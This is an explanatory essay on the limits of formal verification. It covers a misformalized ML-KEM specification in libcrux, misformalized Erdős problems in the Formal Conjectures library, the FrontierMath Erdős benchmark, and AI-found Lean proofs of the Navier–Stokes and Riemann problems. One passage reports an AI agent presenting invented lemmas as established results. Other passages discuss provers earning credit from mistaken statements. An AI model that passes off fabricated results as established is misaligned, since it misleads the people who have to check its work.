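The formal specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. Someone had apparently copied 1,664 from compression, where it is correct because the divisor is 3,329. With *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0.

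*We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), published by Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of *d* that ML-KEM uses. That is true for four of the values, but when *d* is 11 the formulas disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs.

The program used the correct formula, so this error did not harm users, and a proof connecting the program to the specification would have failed and exposed the mistake. Symbolic Software found that the build accepted the relevant module without checking its proof. The build also skipped the proofs for the encryption step that the specification omitted but the program performed correctly, and for the false lemma that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit. These errors survived because nobody ran the proofs, but running them would not expose a postcondition that is too weak.

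On February 12, Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan had replied to an earlier set of findings. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), he wrote that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that libcrux was still a pre-release library and that Cryspen was making its documentation more precise. He accepted responsibility for one bug, in fallback code for a platform-specific processor instruction. He wrote that no bugs had been found in the verified code so far and invited reports of any. Symbolic Software published its three examples the same day.

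The two accounts conflict on whether the proofs were checked. Bhargavan wrote that all the code must be verified again before any change is merged. Symbolic Software reported that the default settings skipped checking the slow modules and that no automated job turned those checks on. It also accused Cryspen of closing its proposed fixes and later adopting them. Flyingpenguin's blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* quotes Bhargavan as later telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". In August, VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026) listed corrected releases for three libcrux packages.

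Bhargavan also described HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use, which has 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the library's 1,800 lines of unverified C code. These counts include only errors that people noticed, and a missing requirement is harder to notice than a crash.

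## AI provers on open Erdős problems, 2025–2026

A mistake in the formal version of an unsolved mathematics problem is usually harder to notice than a failure in a cryptographic library, because nobody knows what the answer should be. Since 2025, AI provers have attempted hundreds of unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom's website lists more than 1,200 of them. Erdős worded some ambiguously, and he died in 1996, so he cannot clarify them. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Their informal statements are therefore already interpretations before anyone translates them into Lean.

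### The Formal Conjectures library

Most of the Lean versions come from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind opened in May 2025. In *Formal Conjectures* (2026), Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues count 7,559 statements in the library, of which 1,642 are open conjectures, 2,923 are solved problems, and most of the rest are tests. Contributors who add a new definition are encouraged to prove simple facts about it, much as someone defining "prime" might check that 7 is prime and 8 is not.

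People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. Mathlib maintainers and other experts also audited the first set of problems before the library opened. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand but used AI tools for most of the recent ones.

Despite these precautions, contributors have had to fix 291 misformalizations:

| Source of the error | Number | Example |
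|---|---|---|
| Lean's notation | 9 | A misplaced bracket changed "is *f*(*n*)/*n* unbounded?" to "is *f*(*n*)/*n* itself infinite for infinitely many *n*?" |
| Lean's types and operations | 103 | A polynomial with "odd coefficients" needed infinitely many of them, although all those above its degree are 0 |
| A changed or missing condition | 140 | A question about whether a graph exists fixed its set of vertices in advance |
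| An unstated convention | 23 | A question meant for large *N* also covered *N* = 1 |
| A copying error in the literature | 15 | "At most" in one paper by Erdős became "equal to" in the next |
| A mathematical error in the original | 1 | Erdős problem 728 |

The *N* = 1 example comes from a list of open problems by the mathematician Ben Green. The problem is whether, given two fairly large sets of numbers between 1 and *N*, some number from the first plus some number from the second must be composite. If *N* is 1, the only possible sum is 1 + 1 = 2, which is prime, so the Lean statement was false. Altogether, 39 of the 291 errors began in the informal text, so even a literal translation would have been wrong.

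Problems that ask for a value carry another risk, because the type of the answer can change the meaning of the statement. In Lean, the unfinished equation `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry` has two correct completions. If a prover fills in the natural number 0, Lean uses natural-number division, which rounds 1/2 down to 0. If it fills in the rational number 1, Lean uses ordinary division. The library now declares each answer's type in advance, so a prover can't choose between the two.

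Firsching and colleagues also audited a fixed set of 100 statements from the library, which gives an error rate that the 291 repairs don't. They found 14 unfaithful statements, which is a minimum. Seven differed slightly from the intended problem but were at least as hard, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. The earlier benchmark audits did not report a count of weaker statements. None of the 100 statements was an open conjecture, and half were tests or other supporting statements, so the rate among open problems may well be different.

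### Erdős problem 124

In late November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave the library's version of Erdős problem 124 to Aristotle, a prover built by Harmonic. Aristotle produced a complete Lean proof without human help. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the statement was correct and that the literature did not already contain a solution.

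The problem starts with a set of different bases, each at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7. For each base, choose a number whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1, then add the chosen numbers together. Can every sufficiently large number be written this way? The bases *d*₁, …, *d*ᵣ must satisfy

1/(*d*₁ − 1) + … + 1/(*d*ᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

For 3, 4 and 7, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

A number with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 is a sum of distinct powers of 3 (1, 3, 9 and so on). The same holds for base 4 (1, 4, 16 and so on) and base 7 (1, 7, 49 and so on). The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of three such numbers, one for each base.

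The proof is short:

1. Arrange all the coins in ascending order: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, …
2. If each coin is worth at most one more than the total of the coins before it, every amount can be paid. Each new coin then extends the range of payable amounts without leaving a gap.
3. Suppose the next coin is worth *u*. The coins from base *d* worth less than *u* are 1, *d*, *d*² and so on, and their total is (the next power of *d* − 1)/(*d* − 1). The next power is at least *u*, so this total is at least (*u* − 1)/(*d* − 1).
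4. Adding these totals over all the bases gives at least *u* − 1, because the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. This is exactly what step 2 requires.

The argument shows that *every* whole number can be written this way, although the question was only about sufficiently large ones. This suggests that the question was easier than intended.

Erdős had asked a harder version with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Li in a 1996 paper. It removes the coins worth 1, and possibly more of the small ones, and requires that the bases have no common factor. Without that requirement, all the bases could be multiples of 3, and only multiples of 3 could be paid. The short proof no longer works because it starts from the smallest amounts, and some of these can't be paid without the coins worth 1. With bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, no combination of the remaining coins makes 1, 2, 5, 6 or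 8.

In the discussion that Nguyễn started, Bloom confirmed that Aristotle had solved a problem Erdős had actually posed, in two fairly obscure collections published in 1997. He compared its difficulty to a competition problem's and doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it. He suggested that Erdős might have meant the harder version and misstated it, but called this pure speculation. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved one version of the problem, not the main one.

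If Erdős did make a slip, it was in the informal statement, not in the translation. According to Firsching and colleagues, the Lean version also had a fault: it initially included an unintended extra hypothesis, which made the theorem weaker. Aristotle's proof did not need the hypothesis, so it also proved the theorem without it. Gerhart and Yelowitz had treated an unused condition as a warning sign, but here, because the condition was unused, the mistake did not weaken the result.

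### Nine solved statements, seven problems

In the same discussion, Joseph Myers suggested running an AI system on everything in Formal Conjectures and reporting the successes, the failures and the misformalizations it exposed. Google DeepMind soon did something similar for the Erdős problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes running an AI agent on all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems that the library contained in early February 2026.

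In this agent, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a Lean proof and edits it in response to Lean's error messages. It can pass smaller steps to AlphaProof, a prover that Google DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning. The agent solved nine statements for a few hundred dollars each. After each success, experts checked that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture.

Nine solved statements are not nine solved Erdős problems, because the library divides some problems into parts and also includes variants. Epoch AI counts seven problems, four of them unambiguously resolved:

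| Problem | Statements solved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 125, 152, 846 | 3 | Resolved |
| 26 | 1 | Resolved, through a variant |
| 741 | 2 | Marked solved, but one part depends on the meaning of "density" |
| 12 | 2 | One of three parts remains open |
| 138 | 1 | The main question remains open |

The agent's proof for problem 26 received a "resolved" verdict, but it didn't answer an open question of Erdős's, because Imre Ruzsa had already found a counterexample. Erdős had asked whether, for certain sets of numbers, one can always add the same number *k* to every member so that almost all integers are divisible by at least one member of the new set. The agent disproved a weaker claim posed by Gérald Tenenbaum, in which the share of integers divisible by a member only has to come as close to 100% as one likes. It constructed a set for which that share stays below 75% whatever *k* is, which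 is a stronger result than Ruzsa's.

Problem 138 concerns *W*(*k*), the smallest *N* such that every two-colouring of the numbers from 1 to *N* contains *k* equally spaced numbers of the same colour. The main question is whether *W*(*k*) grows faster than every exponential function. Erdős also asked whether the gap between *W*(*k*) and *W*(*k* + 1) grows without limit, and the agent proved that this gap is at least *k*. Adding up these gaps gives a lower bound on *W*(*k*) of only about *k*²/2, which grows far more slowly than an exponential function.

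Problem 12 asks how dense an infinite set can be if no member divides the sum of two larger ones. The agent solved the first two parts separately, although the answer to the second implies the answer to the first. The paper's summary table also understates the first result. It lists the set as having a certain number of members up to *N* for infinitely many *N*, whereas the theorem guarantees this for all sufficiently large *N*. The error does not affect the Lean proof.

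### Three meanings of "density"

Problem 741 asks about sets with positive "density", a word with several meanings. A set's *natural density* is the limit, as *N* grows, of the share of the numbers up to *N* that belong to the set. Some sets have no such limit. For example, the share of numbers whose first digit is 1 falls to 11% at 99 and 999 but rises to about 56% at 199 and 1,999, and it keeps moving between these levels as *N* grows. This set has a *lower density* of 1/9 and an *upper density* of 5/9, but no natural density.

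In the first part of problem 741, the sums of pairs of numbers from a set *A* have positive density. Can *A* always be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density? The answer depends on the definition:

| Meaning of "density" | Answer |
|---|---|
| Natural density | No (the agent found a counterexample) |
| Upper density | Yes (the agent found a proof) |
| Lower density | Unknown |

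Under the first definition, a split can fail just because one part's share never approaches a limit. After the agent found its counterexample, Bloom observed that Erdős had probably meant upper density, a plausible reading. The maintainers changed the statement, and the agent proved the new version. The change turned the answer from no to yes, so "the agent solved problem 741" is informative only if the reader knows which definition applies.

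Problem 125 had a similar ambiguity. It asks whether the amounts payable with the coins from problem 124, using only bases 3 and 4, have positive density. The fractions add up to 5/6, so the short proof doesn't apply. The agent first solved the problem for natural density. The maintainers then changed the statement to lower density, and the agent showed that the lower density is zero.

The proof finds an increasing sequence of limits *N* such that the share of payable amounts at each limit is at most 99% of the share at the previous one. The share therefore approaches zero along this sequence. The argument doesn't show that the share stays small between these limits, so the upper density could still be positive, as commenters on Bloom's site pointed out. Epoch AI's description of the problem as unambiguously resolved fits the problem's amended wording better than its original wording, which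 said "density".

### A question the author could clarify

Tsoukalas and colleagues also had a case from Green's list, where they could ask the author what he meant. Problem 57 asks whether two families of functions are the same. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had intended complex-valued ones.

The agent could not immediately solve the intended version. The team then used numerical calculations to find a possible counterexample and wrote a new Lean statement to test whether it worked. The agent proved that it did. In this case, the first proof led to a conversation that exposed the error. With Erdős's problems, Bloom and others have to infer the intended question from old papers.

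Other AI systems, such as Aletheia, write proofs in ordinary language, so an expert has to check every step as well as what the proof proves. The failures of Google DeepMind's agent show why this is difficult. On several unsolved problems, its best attempts relied on unproved lemmas that it presented as established results, but people who checked found that they were invented. A reader of an informal proof might have accepted these lemmas, whereas Lean marked each one as a gap.

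### How FrontierMath Erdős chose its statements

Epoch AI released the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős in September 2026 to measure progress on problems that mathematicians care about. Bloom chose the problems from 652 open problems on his site, taking only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

When Formal Conjectures had several Lean statements of a problem, he picked the one that best represented it. If a problem contained several questions, he chose the one that best captured its "spirit", usually the hardest. For problem 138, he chose the question about exponential growth, not the one that Google DeepMind's agent had solved.

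This process should exclude most of the easy readings that complicated the earlier results. But Bloom wrote the informal statements on the site and also reviewed the Lean versions that Epoch AI produced by autoformalization. He is probably the best person for each job, but if he misread one of Erdős's papers, the mistake could appear in both the English and the Lean.

False statements are a bigger concern in FrontierMath Erdős than in miniF2F, where they could only lower a prover's score. An AI system can succeed on FrontierMath Erdős by proving either a statement or its negation, so it would get credit for disproving a statement that is false only because of a translation error.

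In Epoch AI's main test, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 statements and four other models resolved none. With so few successes, even one misstated problem that was easy to resolve would have changed the result considerably. One of Astra's two results was a disproof of Problem 74, which concerns infinite graphs that are nearly *bipartite*. A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be coloured with two colours so that neighbours always differ. The conjecture is that for every function *f*(*n*) that grows without limit, however slowly, some graph needs infinitely many colours, although removing at most *f*(*n*) edges makes any part with *n* vertices bipartite.

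A single counterexample disproves a claim about every function, so if the Lean statement had accidentally admitted a strange function it was meant to exclude, that function might have been enough. But according to Epoch AI, the argument appears to work for an ordinary function, roughly log *n*/log log *n*, and shows that three colours are always enough, which makes such a loophole unlikely. Bloom's informal explanations of Astra's solutions provide another check on what the proofs establish, though he regards them as placeholders until experts write full papers.

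By October 29, 2026, AI systems and people had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through proofs that OpenAI released that month.

### Using provers to find bad statements

Proof attempts also help people correct these libraries. AlphaProof and other provers regularly try to prove and disprove statements throughout Formal Conjectures. Firsching and colleagues report that when maintainers inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations. This fits the earlier calculation that false successes are most common among famous unsolved problems.

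Erdős problem 918 asks for an infinite graph whose smaller subgraphs each need at most a certain number of colours. A draft Lean version required them to need *exactly* that number, because one of Erdős's papers had left out "at most". AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the draft, which helped the maintainers trace the mistake. Such discoveries also lead Bloom to correct the informal statements on his site. The one-line question in problem 978 gained conditions after several attempts to formalize it.

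This kind of audit works best for mistakes that make a statement easy to prove or disprove. If the mistaken version is as hard as the original, the prover probably can't solve it either, and the mistake remains. As provers improve, the audit catches more of the mistakes in these harder statements.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also used Gemini to formalize 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the Lean definition produced the first few terms of the sequence. This test can catch a wrong definition, but not a mistake in the formal statement of the conjecture, so the team reviewed the resulting proofs by hand. They accepted 44 as solving correctly formalized conjectures that nobody had proved before.

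A flawed statement can still be useful for training. A prover that finds a valid proof of the wrong theorem may learn a technique that works elsewhere. Similarly, AlphaProof has a training mode that prepares it for a hard problem by having it solve AI-generated variants, which don't have to be equivalent to the original. The seven statements in the library audit that differed from the intended problem but were at least as hard would also be reasonable exercises. A statement with contradictory hypotheses is a worse exercise because it rewards the prover for finding the contradiction.

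Formal verification of an announced result is more reliable when the formal statement was written before the proof. In 2026, people announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial maps can be reversed, and a solution to the Hopf problem, a question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. Firsching and colleagues report that formal proofs then confirmed both results against statements already in the library. Those statements could have contained mistakes, but nobody had written them to suit the new proofs.

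## Lean proofs for two Millennium Prize problems, autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and a mathematician at Anthropic announced Lean proofs, found largely by AI, for two of the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. Both problems had official wordings long before the proofs. Mathematicians still disagree about whether OpenAI's proof answers the right question, while the statement of the other proof passed its main checks within a day.

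### Four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = νΔ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*,  div *u* = 0,

where *u* is the velocity, *p* the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and *f* an external force such as gravity. The problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth, with derivatives of every order, can *blow up*, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

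In Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the official description from 2000, a solver may prove any one of four statements:

| Option | Space | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Every smooth starting velocity gives a flow that stays smooth for ever |
| B | Repeating | None | The same |
| C | Unbounded | Any smooth force the solver chooses | For some starting velocity and force, no flow stays smooth for ever |
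| D | Repeating | Any smooth force the solver chooses | The same |

C is weaker than the negation of A, which is that some flow blows up without a force. Proving the negation would also prove C, because zero counts as a smooth force. But a proof of C that uses a nonzero force leaves A undecided, and A and C could both be true. Fefferman explains that he offered four options to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem.

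C would be trivial if the force didn't have to be smooth. Anyone could invent a flow that blows up, put it into the equation and call whatever is left over *f*. The flow would then satisfy the equation by definition, but the force would normally become infinite at the moment of blowup.

Fefferman later had to add to B and D the condition that the pressure also repeat in space. Without it, a fluid at rest with no force on it could start to move as a whole at speed *t*/(1 − *t*), which is infinite at *t* = 1, if the pressure fell steadily in the direction of motion. This doesn't prove D, since the fluid could also stay at rest, but it shows that omitting one condition can allow unintended solutions. A comment on Wikipedia's *Talk:Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness* cites a 2010 paper by Jorma Jormakka as settling the problem as officially stated, and leaves it to the Clay Institute to accept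 the solution or reword the problem.

### OpenAI's smooth force

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D on September 8. The main theorem, as restated in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026), is that for every viscosity there is a smooth force that sets a resting fluid in motion and makes its speed unbounded as *t* approaches 1. The force is zero outside a bounded region, and the fluid's energy stays finite.

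The flow is a vortex that shrinks, stretches and spins faster. As in the trivial recipe, the force is whatever remains when the flow is substituted into the equation, but here it stays smooth. The acceleration, pressure and friction terms all grow without limit but cancel almost exactly. OpenAI contrasts this with inserting an infinite force by hand. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version.

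The force is essential to this example. Without it, a fluid at rest in unbounded space would simply stay at rest.

### The dispute over the force

According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts state the problem without a force because they assumed any blowup would be the same with or without one. On September 21, Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that many experts considered the forced version unnatural and called it a loophole. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but the main problem for the equations was not.

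Diego Córdoba, who with Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the method of building a force that causes blowup, replied that every known fluid is under some external force. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved" (*AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). He wrote the problem statement, so his view counts for a lot, but it doesn't show that he had such a contrived force in mind in 2000.

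Howlett gives the language model too much of the responsibility by writing that it found and exploited the loophole. OpenAI says its staff assigned A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already been working on forced blowup for years. C is also an explicit option in a public document, whereas the empty-list program passed because of an oversight. Even so, most experts had not come to treat the force as important in 26 years of public scrutiny.

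Constantin and colleagues then showed that the choice of force matters. Their argument concerns *analytic* functions, which a power series describes near every point. The values of such a function in any small region determine its values everywhere else. The argument has four steps:

1. OpenAI's flow is exactly symmetric about an axis in a small core around the point of blowup.
2. If the force were analytic, the velocity would also be analytic in space at every moment before the blowup.
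3. The symmetry in the core would therefore extend to a whole ball around it.
4. A fully symmetric flow whose speed and derivatives grow no faster than OpenAI's allows cannot blow up.

Zero force and constant gravity are analytic, but OpenAI's force is not. It is exactly zero outside a bounded region, and an analytic function that is zero throughout any region is zero everywhere.

Howlett concludes that OpenAI's method can never work without a very contrived force, but the theorem covers only flows with a symmetric core and those particular growth rates. A flow that lacked either feature could still blow up without a force. In September, *Regularity for axisymmetric Navier-Stokes with an Euler length* (2026) described the unforced question as open even for flows that are symmetric everywhere.

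Specialists have also been slow to vouch for the proof itself. Constantin and colleagues state that they did not verify it. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, Lei and Ren (2026) call it "a major advance" and rewrite its construction more readably. In November, Zhang (2026) still wrote "if its result is true" in *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations*. He proved that, under some extra conditions, a very similar kind of blowup is impossible even with a smooth force, so OpenAI's blowup would have to depend on a very delicate mechanism.

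Quanta Magazine notes that people also have to confirm that the Lean theorem matches option C. That check couldn't settle Silvestre's objection, because option C itself includes the force, and so would a faithful translation. The suspected mismatch is between option C as informally stated and what it was intended to mean.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) allows for bad wording in five of the problems. If someone finds a counterexample to one of these and the problem "survives after reformulation", the Institute may pay a small award instead of the full prize. For Navier–Stokes and the P versus NP problem, a result in either direction goes through the normal evaluation, so a correct proof of C would be eligible, although the Institute alone decides whether the proof satisfactorily answers the official question. OpenAI says it doesn't intend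 to claim the prize.

### A claimed blowup without a force

On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced what Understanding AI calls a stronger solution. According to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, they claim that the equations can break down without any external force.

If they are right, A or B is false, and the question most mathematicians had in mind is answered. Their proof would also establish the corresponding breakdown option, C or D, with a force of zero. It would not contradict the theorem of Constantin and colleagues, as long as the new flow lacks at least one of the features that theorem assumes. The experts who expected the same answer with or without a force would have been correct, although OpenAI's proof could not have shown this.

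Globes reports that the two released the work before final editing because they feared others would publish first, and that the work had no official recognition. The successful computer checks that Globes describes were of Alpöge's other proof, announced the same day.

### Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis

That other proof was of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for complex numbers *s* with real part above 1 is

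ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend ζ to every complex number except 1. Its zeros, the values of *s* for which ζ(*s*) = 0, govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Riemann conjectured that every zero other than those at −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part 1/2.

Mathlib already contained this conjecture under the name `RiemannHypothesis`. In words, the definition says that a complex number *s* has real part 1/2 whenever

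- ζ(*s*) = 0,
- *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and
- *s* is not 1.

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the second condition excludes exactly −2, −4, −6 and so on. The third condition is there because ζ has a value in Lean at *s* = 1, where the ordinary zeta function is undefined. That value is about −0.98, so the condition doesn't exclude any zeros.

The definition also depends on how Mathlib defines ζ. If ζ were defined as the infinite sum for every *s*, its value in Lean would be 0 wherever the sum doesn't converge. Every number with a negative real part would then be a zero, and the hypothesis would be false. Mathlib constructs ζ differently and includes proofs that it equals the sum when the real part of *s* is above 1 and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties, so a reader can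 confirm that Mathlib's ζ is the right one without studying its construction.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the formal statement. The project also included a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and that work would probably have exposed a serious mistake in the definitions. The American Institute of Mathematics uses Mathlib's statement in a list of problems and explains it as meaning that every zero with real part between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. The two wordings are equivalent because mathematicians have long known that all the other zeros are at the negative even numbers.

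### Checks on 17 million lines of Lean

Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean files, but no readable proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He also warned that his account of Claude's part, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Other mathematicians therefore had little to examine except the Lean code, which had 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

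The newspaper expected that the review could take weeks, but the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as certifying that "both the statement and the proof" are correct. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) and HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describe further checks by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. Together, the checks covered several possible faults:

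| Check | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, using two independent tools | An easier theorem with a similar name |
| List the axioms behind the main theorems | A hidden assumption, such as the hypothesis itself |
| Compile every file and replay it through Lean's kernel | A missing or invalid step |
| Run other proof checkers on the proof | A bug in Lean's kernel |
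| Derive statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis | A mistake in Mathlib's definition |

The theorem was identical to Mathlib's, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in about three. A third checker, lean4lean, stopped at a computation limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The communities ran their checks on an exported copy containing no executable code, so nothing malicious in the original files could interfere.

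The tests with equivalent statements, which HeadTopics reports, are the only ones in the table that examine Mathlib's definition itself. Some equivalents don't mention the zeta function. For example, Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if, for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of *n* is less than

e^γ × *n* × log log *n*,

where γ is about 0.577. A Lean proof of this inequality would establish the hypothesis even if Mathlib had defined ζ wrongly. A proof that merely linked the two statements would be weaker evidence, since any two theorems imply each other.

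Understanding AI writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That overlooks the possibility that the formal statement doesn't match the intended problem, although here the statement is short and had been in use before the proof. The checks were still worth making because, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*, people had recently found mismatched statements or non-standard assumptions in some of the Lean proofs that OpenAI had published.

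Alpöge also claims the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ. Sutherland's checks included theorems of this kind, but the joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis, as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. unwire.hk adds that the proof does not cover wider families of L-functions, which some mathematicians include in the "generalized" hypothesis.

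The proof has since become much shorter. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports versions of 300,000 and 76,000 lines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has published a draft explanation of the methods, but the Fields medallist James Maynard said no human yet fully understood the argument.

### The Clay Institute's position

On November 22, the Institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as "Unsolved". In December, IBTimes Australia reported that the Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance". But he said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that any award would have to wait until formal verification was complete.

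Under the 2018 rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, normally a refereed one, then survive at least two years of examination and win general acceptance among mathematicians. Unless the Institute changes those rules, it cannot award a prize for either problem before late 2028.
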